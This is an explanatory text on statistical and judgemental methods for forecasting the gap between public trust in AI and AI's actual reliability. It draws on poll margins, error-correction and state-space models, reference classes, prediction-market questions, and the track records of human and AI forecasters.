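A poll's result will change a little from one survey to the next even if nobody changes their mind, because each survey reaches different people. How much it changes depends partly on the design effect, the ratio of the poll's variance to that of a simple random sample of the same size. Pollsters weight responses to match the population, so if they reach too few young men, they count each one more heavily. This makes the result less precise because it depends more on a few people's answers. With a design effect of 1.67, a survey of 1,300 people is only as precise as a simple random sample of about 780.

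Suppose 21% of those 1,300 people trust AI's information most of the time. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(1.67 × 0.21 × 0.79 ÷ 1,300) = 2.9 points

A second survey has a similar margin of its own. For independent samples, the margin for the difference between them is √2 times as large:

√2 × 2.9 = about 4 points

A fall from 21% to 18% would be indistinguishable from noise. If trust were falling by one point a year, two surveys would have to be about four years apart to have an even chance of detecting the decline. For a share near 50%, a change would have to be about five points to stand out from noise.

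Interviewing the same people again reduces the noise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 Americans each, the first in February and March and the second in June and July. Of the 1,330 people in the first, 1,241 (93%) also took part in the second. Support for building data centres nearby fell from 21% to 14%. This isn't a measure of trust, but the starting share is similar to the one in the example above.

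| How Annenberg compared the surveys | Change in support | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| As two independent samples | −6.9 points | ±3.9 |
| Each person with their own earlier answer | −7.1 points | ±3.1 |

Annenberg would have needed about 2,100 people in each survey to get a margin of ±3.1 points from independent samples. The panel helps because a sample with too many enthusiasts has the same enthusiasts both times, so much of the error cancels. If r is the correlation between people's first and second answers, re-interviewing multiplies the margin by about √(1 − r). Annenberg found correlations of 0.55 to 0.66 using the full range of answers. The improvement in the table corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.4, probably because sorting people into supporters and everyone else discards information.

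Even a panel can't detect a very small change. The share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country fell by 2.4 points between the surveys, or by 1.4 points among people interviewed twice, and both changes were within the margin of error. Panels can also become less representative, since people drop out and those who stay may pay more attention to AI because they are repeatedly asked about it. Comparing the panel with a fresh sample every year or two would show whether this had happened.

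A change that is too large to be noise can also mislead. The share of Annenberg's respondents who used AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16%, and the share who hadn't used it in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. Perhaps people use AI less in summer, when schools are closed and many workers are on holiday. Comparing the same months each year would show whether that was the reason.

This movement also complicates comparisons between users and non-users, because some of the people Annenberg classed as non-users in the summer had been users in the spring. An analyst should assign people to groups at the first interview and keep them there in later ones. The difference between the groups also depends on the question. In the summer survey, 29% of heavy users and 9% of non-users expected AI to be good for the country, but the two groups were almost equally likely to expect it to harm privacy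 (69% and 68%). Analysts could tell which group was closer to the truth only by asking how accurate people expect AI to be.

### Reading indicators in pairs

A forecaster who follows eight indicators will often see one move by chance. If the indicators are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. The chance that two particular indicators both give false alarms is only one in 400, so movement in both is stronger evidence of a real change. Pairs are also useful because one indicator can rule out an explanation that fits the other.

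Falling checking rates, for example, could mean that people have become complacent or that they have learned which answers need checking. The error detection rate helps to separate these. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and people recognise every mistake they check:

| | Answers checked | Mistakes caught | Mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 60 | 6 | 4 |
| Later, if people have become more selective | 30 | 6 | 4 |
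| Later, if people have become complacent | 30 | 3 | 7 |

Someone who checks 30% of answers at random will catch about 30% of the mistakes. The selective users catch 60%, so they must be good at choosing which answers to check, and they have halved their effort without missing more mistakes. The complacent users choose no better than chance and now miss nearly twice as many mistakes as before.

If a model becomes more reliable, people may catch a smaller share of its mistakes and still be harmed less. If a better model made only four mistakes in 100 answers, people who caught 30% of them would miss about three, fewer than the four they missed at first. However, people who see fewer mistakes may also come to expect too much of the model.

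Researchers have to plant errors to measure how well users detect them, because users can't report the mistakes they missed. Liu and colleagues built a set of 1,300 legal excerpts, many with planted errors such as altered page numbers and misstated rulings, and used it to test AI checkers. GPT-5, working as an agent with access to legal databases, caught 84.4% of the errors, but its overall score implies that about six in ten of its alarms were false. Lawyers could take the same test every year. Their false alarms would matter as much as their catches, because a lawyer who rejected every citation would catch every error but badly undertrust the system.

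## Forecasting with statistical models

The simplest statistical forecast is that next year's trust will equal this year's, plus or minus some noise:

trust next year = trust this year + noise

A random walk model forecasts that the next value will equal the latest one. In March 2026, 21% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they could trust AI's information at least most of the time, so the forecast for March 2027 is also 21%. Franses (2019) notes that forecasters often use a random walk as the benchmark for a new method.

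This benchmark is hard to beat when the series is short, because a forecaster has to estimate any more complicated model from a few noisy polls. *Fitting models to short time series*, a post on the statistician's blog Hyndsight, describes a test on 144 series with fewer than 20 observations each. Software chose a random walk for 32 of them, a model with one parameter (a number estimated from the data) for 95, and a more complex model for only 17. *Forecasting very short time series*, a textbook version of the exercise, gives 54 and 73 for the first two groups. In both versions, 127 of the 144 series were given a model with at most one parameter.

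The noise determines how wide the forecast should be. If trust typically moves by 3 points a year in either direction, the 95% range around 21% is about ±6 points after one year and ±12 after four. The range only doubles when the time quadruples because independent yearly changes partly cancel, so uncertainty grows with the square root of time.

A forecast of no change in trust isn't a forecast of no change in the trust gap, because reliability may change in the meantime.

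### Extending a trend

A trend forecast assumes that trust will keep changing at its past rate. In Morning Consult's polls, the share of Americans who trust AI "a lot" or "some" fell from 44% to 37% in the nine months to May 2026. A straight line through those two figures reaches zero in 2030 and then turns negative.

To avoid impossible forecasts, analysts can convert each share to a logistic scale before they draw the line:

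log-odds = ln(share ÷ (100 − share))

A share of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6, so each further step towards 100% covers more distance on the new scale. The analyst extends the line there and converts the results back to percentages:

| Forecast for | Straight line | Logistic scale |
|---|---|---|
| May 2027 | 28% | 28% |
| May 2028 | 18% | 21% |
| May 2030 | 0% | 11% |
| May 2032 | −19% | 5% |

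*Forecasting within limits* (Hyndman, 2014) gives a version of the logistic transformation that works for any upper and lower limit. A 95% range on the logistic scale remains a 95% range after conversion back to the original scale.

The logistic scale keeps a forecast within the possible range, but it can't show whether the trend will last. For Morning Consult's average net trust in AI brands, extending the rise from January to October 2025 would have given 16 points for April 2026, while a no-change forecast would have given 12. The actual figure was 8.5, so the trend forecast's error would have been more than twice that of the no-change forecast. The comparison puts the trend forecast at a disadvantage because October was a peak, but a forecaster couldn't have known that in October.

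### The error-correction model

Neither of these methods uses any information about reliability. An error-correction model does, by assuming that trust moves towards a long-run level that depends on reliability:

change in trust = β × (change in reliability) − λ × (last year's trust − its long-run level) + noise

long-run level = k₀ + k₁ × (last year's reliability)

The immediate response is β. If β is 0.3 and reliability rises by ten points, trust rises by three points in the same year. The correction rate, λ, is the share of the distance to its long-run level that trust closes each year. If trust is ten points below that level and λ is 0.2, trust rises by two points. The noise covers everything else that moves a poll, from scandals to sampling error.

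Setting k₀ to 0 and k₁ to 1 makes the long-run relation one-to-one, which assumes that people eventually expect the system's actual success rate. If people miss many of a system's mistakes, k₀ might be 5 instead, and the model would correct trust towards a level permanently five points above reliability.

If nothing else changes, a share (1 − λ)ⁿ of any deviation remains after n years. The half-life is the time until half of it has gone:

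half-life = ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − λ)

This gives 3.1 years for a λ of 0.2, one year for 0.5 and 13.5 years for 0.05.

Suppose an analyst measures expected and actual accuracy on the same tasks. There is no immediate response, the long-run relation is one-to-one, λ is 0.2 and reliability rises by 4 points a year. Trust falls further behind until it is also rising by 4 points a year. Since it closes a fifth of the distance each year, that happens when the distance is

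4 ÷ 0.2 = 20 points

A 20-point lag means trust is five years out of date, because reliability improves by 4 points a year. If trust immediately reflects a share β of each improvement, the lag is (1 − β) × 4 ÷ λ, or 10 points if β is 0.5.

The full lag takes a long time to develop. If trust and reliability both start at 60%, undertrust is 4 points after one year, 13 after five, and 18 after ten, by which time reliability has reached 100%.

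### When reliability stalls or falls

Now suppose that the system is right 80% of the time, people expect 60%, and the 20-point lag has already developed. The table shows what the same model predicts if reliability keeps rising by 4 points a year, stops changing, or falls by 4 points a year:

| Year | Rising: reliability | Rising: trust | Stalled: reliability | Stalled: trust | Falling: reliability | Falling: trust |
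|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 60% | 80% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| 1 | 84% | 64% | 80% | 64% | 76% | 64% |
| 3 | 92% | 72% | 80% | 70% | 68% | 68% |
| 4 | 96% | 76% | 80% | 72% | 64% | 68% |
| 5 | 100% | 80% | 80% | 73% | 60% | 67% |

When reliability stalls, the gap closes by itself, and about half of it is gone after three years. When reliability falls, trust keeps rising for four years because people are still catching up with earlier improvements. Undertrust disappears in about three years and overtrust replaces it, even though people are no more credulous than before.

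After one year, trust is 64% in all three cases, so a forecaster with only the poll could not tell whether the system was getting better or worse.

### Estimating how fast trust adjusts

No poll on trust in AI has run long enough to estimate λ, so the 0.2 is only an illustration, but there are some estimates for political opinion. *Taking Time Seriously* (De Boef and Keele, 2008) reanalysed Americans' approval of Congress from 1974 to 1993 and found that approval closed about 22% of the distance to its long-run level each quarter, a half-life of about eight months. Even with almost twenty years of quarterly data, the standard error was 6 points, so the half-life could be anywhere from five to twenty months.

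Good Morning America reports an estimate that the effect of inflation on consumer sentiment fades by about 50% a year, though the data behind the model included only two bouts of high inflation. The estimate for Congress is equivalent to 63% a year. If trust in AI adjusted by 50% a year, the lag in the example would be 8 points instead of 20. Trust in AI could well adjust more slowly, because people see prices every week and Congress is often in the news, while few people see a count of a chatbot's mistakes.

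Estimates of the long-run relation are even less certain, because the analyst calculates k₁ by dividing another estimate by λ. When λ is small, a slight error in it can change k₁ greatly. De Boef and Keele also reanalysed a study of taxes on labour in rich countries. The original model implied that loosening controls on capital eventually cut tax rates by 88 points. A more general model, in which the timing of the effects wasn't fixed in advance, gave an estimate of about 4 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

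Researchers also disagree about what can be inferred from λ. Grant and Lebo argue that political scientists often misuse error-correction models. A series that fluctuates around a stable average will nearly always produce a λ above zero, because it returns to that average whatever happens to the other series. Keele, Linn and Webb (2016) defend the model in *Erratum for Keele, Linn, and Webb (2016)*, replying that λ measures only the speed of adjustment. An analyst has to test the long-run effect, k₁, to learn whether trust follows reliability at all.

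That test can also give false positives. Keele and colleagues simulated pairs of unrelated series with 100 observations each. When both series drifted very slowly, as opinion often does, the test found a long-run relation 15% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With 250 observations, the rate was still 12%.

Both sides agree that the two series must be of compatible kinds. The share of people who trust AI can't exceed 100%, while METR's time horizons have been doubling every few months, so no stable long-run relation can connect the two. A forecaster should therefore model trust with a success rate rather than with the length of task AI can complete.

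### Separating real change from noise

All these models treat a poll result as if it were the public's actual level of trust. A state-space model treats the actual level as unknown and uses two equations:

actual trust now = actual trust last time + real change

poll result = actual trust now + pollster's offset + sampling noise

The offset is a constant difference due to a pollster's wording, answer options and survey method. Suppose the model's last estimate of trust was 22%, with a standard error of 1.5 points, and that opinion typically moves by 2 points a year. A year later, uncertainty about trust has grown to √(1.5² + 2²), or 2.5 points. A new poll, also with a standard error of 1.5 points, then finds 18%. The weight the model gives the new poll is

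2.5² ÷ (2.5² + 1.5²) = 0.74

The estimate therefore moves 74% of the way from 22% to 18%, to about 19%. If opinion typically moved by only half a point a year, the estimate would move 53% of the way, to about 20%, because more of the drop would probably be noise.

Offsets let an analyst combine polls that ask different questions, but only if the pollsters repeat those questions. A model could attribute the whole difference between NORC's 50% and Quinnipiac's 21% to wording. Because NORC has asked its question only once, its offset would account for the entire result, and the poll would not help estimate whether trust is rising or falling.

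The Chicago Fed's *Reassessing the Relationship Between Consumer Sentiment and Spending* (2026) uses a related method to check the University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment. Michigan moved its survey from the telephone to the web in April 2024. The Chicago Fed's economists combined the Michigan index with another monthly survey and four daily measures in a model that let the index's error drift over time. They didn't give the model the date of the switch, but it detected a break in early 2024. The estimated error was about 10 points just after the switch and had grown to between 25 and 30 points by 2026.

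The web survey alone probably doesn't explain an error that large, since nearly all the other measures also come from online data and one survey uses Michigan's own questions. The method also defines error as whatever sets Michigan apart from the other measures, so if Michigan's respondents expressed real gloom that the others missed, it would be counted as error.

### How many surveys each method needs

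Keele and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least ten observations for each parameter. It gives these rough minimums:

| Method | What the analyst estimates | Surveys needed |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Size of the noise | 1 for the forecast, about 10 for its range |
| Trend | Starting level and slope | About 20 |
| Error correction | β, λ, k₀ and k₁ | About 40, each with a matching reliability test |
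| State-space, three pollsters | Size of real changes and two offsets relative to the third pollster | About 30, with overlapping dates |

These numbers are optimistic, because the rule assumes independent observations and successive polls tend to resemble each other. Keele and colleagues consider anything under 250 observations a small sample. Hyndsight rejects fixed minimums, since the number needed depends on how noisy the data are. *Data length*, a page in the Forecast Pro manual, explains that the software will try to fit a trend to as few as five observations, but with four or fewer it just averages recent values.

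The period the surveys cover matters as well as their number. Forty yearly polls would take about four decades, while forty monthly polls would take just over three years. If λ is 0.2 a year, three years is only about one half-life. Keele and colleagues warn that a correction rate near zero may simply mean that the series ended before it had time to return to its long-run level.

With only two or three surveys, a forecaster has to borrow some of these numbers from earlier technologies. The typical size of a yearly change is the easiest to borrow, but it varies greatly between technologies. Pew's figure for the fairness of search engines changed by 2 points in eight years, while AAA's figure for fear of self-driving cars changed by 13 points between 2022 and 2023.

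A no-change forecast on the logistic scale, starting from Quinnipiac's 21%, gives a 95% range of 19% to 23% after four years if opinion is as volatile as it was for search engines. The range widens to 6% to 51% with the volatility seen for self-driving cars. Both ranges are crude because they rest on very few polls and on questions about fairness and fear. The wider one is the safer choice because AI is changing quickly and is often in the news.

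Forecasters can't estimate λ from earlier technologies, because polls of trust in those technologies are too few or too inconsistent. They can instead try several values, perhaps from 0.05 to 0.6 a year, and report how much the forecast changes.

### Does opinion follow the facts?

Models that predict public opinion from data can be tested over a much longer period on the economy than on AI, because monthly economic surveys and official statistics go back decades. For most of that time, opinion followed the data, but the relationship then weakened. Krugman's *Lies, Damned Lies and Economic Vibes* notes that analysts could once predict sentiment fairly well from the "misery index" (inflation plus unemployment). The Chicago Fed found that the correlation between the University of Michigan's sentiment index and growth in consumer spending averaged 0.69 before 2020 and has since fallen to about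 zero.

Morris (2026), in *Here's a model of consumer sentiment that doesn't suck*, trained a standard model on data up to 2016 to predict sentiment from unemployment, inflation and share prices. After 2020, people were on average 19 index points gloomier than the model predicted. Morris argues that people were reacting to the level of prices, which stayed high after inflation slowed. He added a measure of how far the prices of food, housing and vehicles were above their earlier trend, relative to the inflation people were used to, and the typical error fell from 21.4 points to 8.7.

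This is a large improvement, but Morris chose the new variable after sentiment had collapsed, which made it easier to find one that fit. He also tested the model on the high inflation of the 1970s and early 1980s, where the typical error was 9.6 points with the new variable and 9.7 without it. Adding the variable therefore did no harm in that period, but the difference is too small to show that it helps.

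Sentiment can also seem unrelated to actual conditions when an analyst compares it with the wrong measure. According to LSE's *People may be thinking that the US economy is poor* (2024), Americans' answers about past economic conditions tend to track forward-looking indicators, such as new orders and housing permits. Trust in AI might similarly track the worst mistakes people hear about, or their expectations of next year's models, more closely than average accuracy. A forecaster can test several measures of reliability, but each one she adds makes a chance match more likely.

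The size of the response may vary too. Morris reports research by Derek Epp and Christopher Wlezien in which the same bad economic news lowered sentiment by 13 points after good times and 8 points after bad times. If trust in AI behaves similarly, a failure after years of steady improvement would lower trust more than the same failure today, and a model with a constant β would underestimate the drop.

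*When Does the Public Get It Right?* (Carlin, Hellwig and colleagues, 2021) found that public opinion in eight Latin American countries followed the economy more closely where people had good information about it. This suggests that λ should be higher for uses of AI with published error rates. Driverless taxis fit this pattern poorly, because Americans became less comfortable with them even as their safety record accumulated.

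Wlezien also developed the best-known model of feedback in public opinion, which compares the public to a thermostat. People have a preferred level of government spending, and their demand for more is the difference between that level and the actual one:

demand for more spending = preferred spending − actual spending

In the thermostat model, public demand for more government spending falls when spending rises. Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022) describes evidence from Wlezien and Stuart Soroka that news coverage gives a good signal of which way policy is moving, and that the public as a whole responds to it, not just the best-informed. This is encouraging for error-correction models because it shows that people can respond to changes they don't follow closely. But the thermostat model describes what people want from government, so it applies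 more directly to demand for AI regulation than to beliefs about AI's accuracy.

It also doesn't fit every issue. According to *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, it works for issues that divide the parties but fails for those that don't, while opinion on issues of cultural change follows long trends. Americans' confidence that AI acts in the public interest looks like a partisan issue, since Democrats and Republicans swapped positions between 2024 and 2026. How accurate people expect AI to be may be a different type of issue, so a model that forecasts one well could fail on the other.

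### When the models fail

A shock can change the long-run relation between trust and reliability. An error-correction model treats any unexplained drop in trust as temporary, so after a lasting drop it will wrongly forecast a recovery every year. A run of errors in the same direction is a warning sign of such a change. If errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, five in a row would fall in the same direction only one time in 16.

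Even in hindsight, it can be hard to tell whether a change is a deviation or a new normal. In Econbrowser's *Detrended Sentiment* (2026), American consumers look close to normal against a flexible trend that adjusts to the lower level of sentiment since 2022, but gloomier than unemployment and inflation would predict.

Changing a poll question can create a false shock in the data. Between 2025 and 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll revised the list of activities in its question about AI use, dropping emails and conversations and adding medical advice, personal advice and companionship, among others. The share of respondents who said they never use AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. Some of the fall may have come from the new list, which could have reminded people of uses they had forgotten. A state-space model can estimate a new offset after such a change, but only if other polls kept their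 questions the same or the pollster asked both versions during the same period.

Trust may also not respond to reliability at all, in which case k₁ is zero and the gap depends on reliability alone. If trust and reliability both start at 60% and reliability rises by 4 points a year, undertrust grows by 4 points a year until reliability reaches 100%. Early polls couldn't distinguish a lack of response from slow adjustment. With a λ of 0.2, the accuracy people expect would rise by less than 1 point in the first two years and by 2.2 points in three. Even a survey that asked 1,000 people to estimate accuracy as a percentage would have only about a 50% chance of detecting the three-year change.

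## Forecasting with past cases, expert panels and prediction markets

Statistical models need a longer run of polls than anyone has yet collected on AI. Until those polls exist, a forecaster can start from what happened to earlier technologies and adjust for the differences using her own judgement or other people's.

### Starting from past cases

Reference-class forecasting begins with a set of similar past cases. The forecaster calculates how often the outcome of interest occurred in them, which is the base rate, and only then adjusts for how the current case differs. Starting from the base rate makes it harder to talk oneself into an extreme forecast, because each adjustment needs a reason.

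Here is what the three technologies in earlier sections offer:

| | Starting sign of the trust gap | Speed of change in stated trust | After bad publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Unknown, though some drivers overtrusted particular directions | Unknown, for lack of comparable polls | Use almost certainly kept growing despite reports of deaths |
| Search engines | Probably overtrust in the ranking, unknown for the information | 2 points in eight years, for fairness | No polls around a scandal |
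| Wikipedia | Perhaps undertrust | Unknown, with one poll 13 years after launch | Use grew after the 2005 hoax, effect on trust unknown |

Only the last column supports even a rough base rate. Use grew after bad publicity in both cases with any evidence, but a rate of 100% would be silly after two cases. Laplace's rule of succession, a common remedy, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

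base rate = (2 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2) = 75%

So a forecaster might start from a 75% chance that people will use AI more in the years after its next big scandal. The table is much less useful for forecasting the trust gap, because one technology may have started with overtrust and another with undertrust, and the only measured speed comes from a question about fairness.

AI also differs from all three cases in ways that should affect the forecast. Developers replace AI models every few months, so old impressions go out of date faster. AI does far more kinds of work than a sat-nav, which is a reason to forecast each use separately. And because its errors are fluent, users may notice fewer of them, which makes overtrust more likely than the past cases suggest. The three cases don't show how large any of these adjustments should be.

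A worse problem is that all three technologies survived. People remember sat-navs, Google and Wikipedia because the public kept using them, so a class of such cases will nearly always predict that use recovers. A fairer class would include passenger airships, which never recovered from the Hindenburg fire, and Google Flu Trends, which Google stopped publishing after it badly overestimated flu. It would also include nuclear power and genetically modified food, which many people have continued to distrust, and the lie detector, which people still believe in despite weak evidence. If use had kept growing after bad publicity in only one of these five cases, the base rate would fall from 75% to (3 + 1) ÷ (7 + 2), or 44%.

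Hand-picking failures can also bias the reference class. It would be better to set a rule for inclusion before looking at any outcomes, such as including every consumer technology that reached a tenth of households in a given period, and then to study a random sample of the technologies that qualify.

### Writing questions that can be settled

Nobody publishes the trust gap for the general public, so nobody could settle a bet on whether it will widen in 2027. A forecaster can instead ask one question about trust and one about reliability, each with a named source, a threshold and a date:

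- **Trust.** In the first Quinnipiac University Poll of 2027 to ask how much of the time people can trust the information generated by AI, will the published shares for "almost all of the time" and "most of the time" add up to at least 24%?
- **Reliability.** Will the next audit of AI assistants' news answers by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, if published by 31 December 2027, find major accuracy problems in 10% of answers or fewer? The 2025 audit found them in 20%.

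The answers can't be subtracted to give the size of the gap, but they do suggest which way each side is moving.

Each question also needs a rule for what happens if the source changes. These two should be void if the pollster changes its answer options, if the auditors change their method, or if no result appears by the end of 2027. In one tournament, 30 of the 327 questions had to be thrown out, according to *FutureEval Spring Results* from the forecasting site Metaculus. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a question about OpenAI's risk rating for persuasion that had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category during the year.

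Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money. Traders buy shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. One carefully worded Manifold question, *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks*, concerns the last YouGov poll of 2026. It includes a formula, the answers to add together and the poll wordings that count. At one point traders put the probability that more Americans would see drawbacks than benefits at roughly 85%.

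Manifold's *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2026, according to Gallup* is less carefully worded. It resolves "yes" if more people than in 2024 say AI will do more good than harm, "i.e. 13% or higher". But the 2024 figure was 13%, so a 13% result would meet the stated threshold without being an increase. The market price was 33%, which may partly reflect guesses about how the question's creator would rule.

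### From a base rate to a probability

The natural starting point for the trust question is no change from the 21% that the Quinnipiac University Poll found in March 2026. The poll's only earlier result was one point higher. With just two results, the forecaster has little evidence of how far the figure usually moves and has to build a range from other information.

The poll's margin of error implies a standard error of about 1.4 points at this level of trust. Two such polls would typically differ by 1.9 points through sampling alone. If real opinion typically moves by another 2.3 points a year, which is an assumption, the total is

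√(1.9² + 2.3²) = 3 points

To reach 24% after rounding, the result has to be about 23.5% or more, which is 2.5 points above the last one. On a normal curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, a rise of at least that size has a 20% chance.

The next step is to adjust the forecast for recent survey evidence. AP-NORC (2026) found that Americans' confidence in AI-generated information had improved somewhat since 2024, although 49% still had little or none. Daily chatbot use rose from 6% to 11% over the same period. Moving the centre of the forecast up one point, to 22%, raises the probability to 31%. A forecaster who put more weight on the recent fall in general trust measured by Morning Consult might move the centre down to 20% and get 12%. AP-NORC's question is closer to Quinnipiac's, since both concern information, so 30% seems reasonable. This is still a judgement, and moving the centre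 by one point changes the probability more than refining the arithmetic would.

The Brier rule scores the forecast once the answer is known. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A forecast of 30% scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if trust reaches 24%, and 0.3² = 0.09 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

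Under this rule, a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes 30% and says so, her expected score is (0.3 × 0.49) + (0.7 × 0.09) = 0.21. If she says 10% to look decisive, it is (0.3 × 0.81) + (0.7 × 0.01) = 0.25, which is worse. A single score can't show how skilled she is, because even a good 30% forecast should look wrong three times in ten. She needs dozens of settled questions before her average means much.

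### Why the two forecasts don't add up to one

Suppose the forecaster gives a 30% chance that trust reaches 24% and a 60% chance that the audit finds the improvement in accuracy. She would like to know how likely it is that AI improves and trust doesn't follow. The two probabilities can't tell her, because the answer depends on whether the events tend to happen together:

| | If unrelated | If the correlation is 0.3 |
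|---|---|---|
| Trust and accuracy both reach the threshold | 18% | 25% |
| Only accuracy does | 42% | 35% |
| Only trust does | 12% | 5% |
| Neither does | 28% | 35% |

Both columns fit her original forecasts. At the extremes, the chance that only accuracy reaches its threshold could be anywhere from 30% to 60%.

The same problem would arise with a proper measure of the gap. If forecasts of expected and measured accuracy each had a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95% range for the difference would be about ±14 points if the two were uncorrelated and ±6 points if their correlation were 0.8. Few people can judge a correlation intuitively, so it is easier to ask for the trust forecast twice, once assuming that accuracy reaches its threshold and once assuming that it doesn't. Answers of 41% and 13% would imply the figures in the right-hand column.

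### How forecasters have done on AI

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its followers to forecast 2025. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* gives 421 respondents, who answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes:

| | Value at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
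| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

A forecast of no change would have been less accurate than the median forecast on all five benchmarks, but six to eight times closer than the median on public opinion. Some respondents had expected job losses and safety worries to push AI up the public's list of problems. Three-quarters of the respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction, above 10%, and people that worried about AI may overestimate how often everyone else thinks about it.

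This single question measures how prominent AI is, not how much people trust it. But it is one of very few scored forecasts of public opinion on AI, and it favours using no change as the starting forecast.

Forecasters have more often underestimated AI's abilities than overestimated them. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Its entrants included experts and "superforecasters". According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament.

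Forecasters with a good general record can still do poorly on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that later occurred on four AI benchmarks, while experts gave 24.6%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI achieved it in July 2025, which gives the two forecasts Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, both close to the worst possible. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that across all 38 questions settled by mid-2025, the two groups performed equally well and both easily beat educated members of the public.

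Forecasters have mostly continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, experts less so, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Cotra, who had come third in AI Digest's 2025 survey, describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) making forecasts of AI's software skill that looked much too low within two months.

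The Institute's expert panel, which started in June 2025, should eventually provide a longer record. Stanford HAI compares the panel's forecasts with the public's, and across 68 forecasts the experts consistently expected faster progress. The median expert expected generative AI to assist 18% of US work hours by 2030, while the public expected 10%. (The summary of Stanford HAI's chapter gives 80% for the experts, which must be a mistake, because the chapter puts the difference at 8.2 points.) These forecasts are about abilities and adoption, though, and most can't be checked for years.

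If forecasters underestimate AI progress and overestimate how much public expectations will change, measured accuracy will tend to rise faster than they predict while the accuracy the public expects stays the same, so overtrust will shrink, or undertrust will grow, by more than they forecast. This holds only to the extent that benchmark gains carry over to everyday reliability, and they often do so only partly.

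### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on short-term questions. Metaculus tests this by matching a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. If an event happens, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

If the bots had said 40% and the professionals 50%, the bots would score −22. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team averaged −20 points a question. By spring 2026 the average was −1.25, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts it at −0.26, indistinguishable from a tie. Using more bots didn't help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.

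The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, using its own benchmark. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, when the superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, but the Institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable over time. The Metaculus results are better evidence because the humans and the bots answered the same new questions.

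Good Judgment also complains that AI systems may just copy market prices. Dominus (2026) checked this in *The Copier Line* and found that no forecaster on the benchmark, human or AI, had clearly beaten the market price it was shown. That matters less for polls on trust, because most have no market to copy. An AI system can forecast the results of hundreds of these polls cheaply, and nobody is likely to pay a team of superforecasters to do that.

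Metaculus instructs its own bots, in their standard prompt, to give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice for forecasting a poll that has moved one point in a year, but poor advice for forecasting AI progress. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that AI forecasters, like human ones, have underestimated that progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it solved one in September.

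### Forecasting what would follow an accident

Some of the most useful questions have an "if" in them. Suppose the condition is that an AI system's error kills at least ten Americans during 2027, and the question is whether Quinnipiac's trust figure will be 17% or lower a year later. A forecaster might say 45% if the accident happens and 17% if it doesn't. If she also thinks the accident has a 5% chance, her overall forecast should be

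(0.05 × 45%) + (0.95 × 17%) = 18%

If she has separately given the same poll result a 30% chance, at least one of her numbers is wrong.

Little evidence supports the 45% forecast. The nearest precedent is the ten-point rise in Americans' fear of self-driving cars around the time of the fatal Uber crash in 2018, but that concerned riding in a car rather than believing an AI's answer. The forecast will also be hard to check, because it is void unless the accident happens. If there is no accident, prediction markets have to refund everyone's money, which is one reason they have been slow to offer such questions.

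Even a good conditional forecast doesn't measure the accident's effect. Fatal errors are more likely in a year when developers release unreliable models, and those models would lower trust even without a fatal error. A regulator who treated the difference between 45% and 17% as the effect of the accident would probably overestimate that effect.

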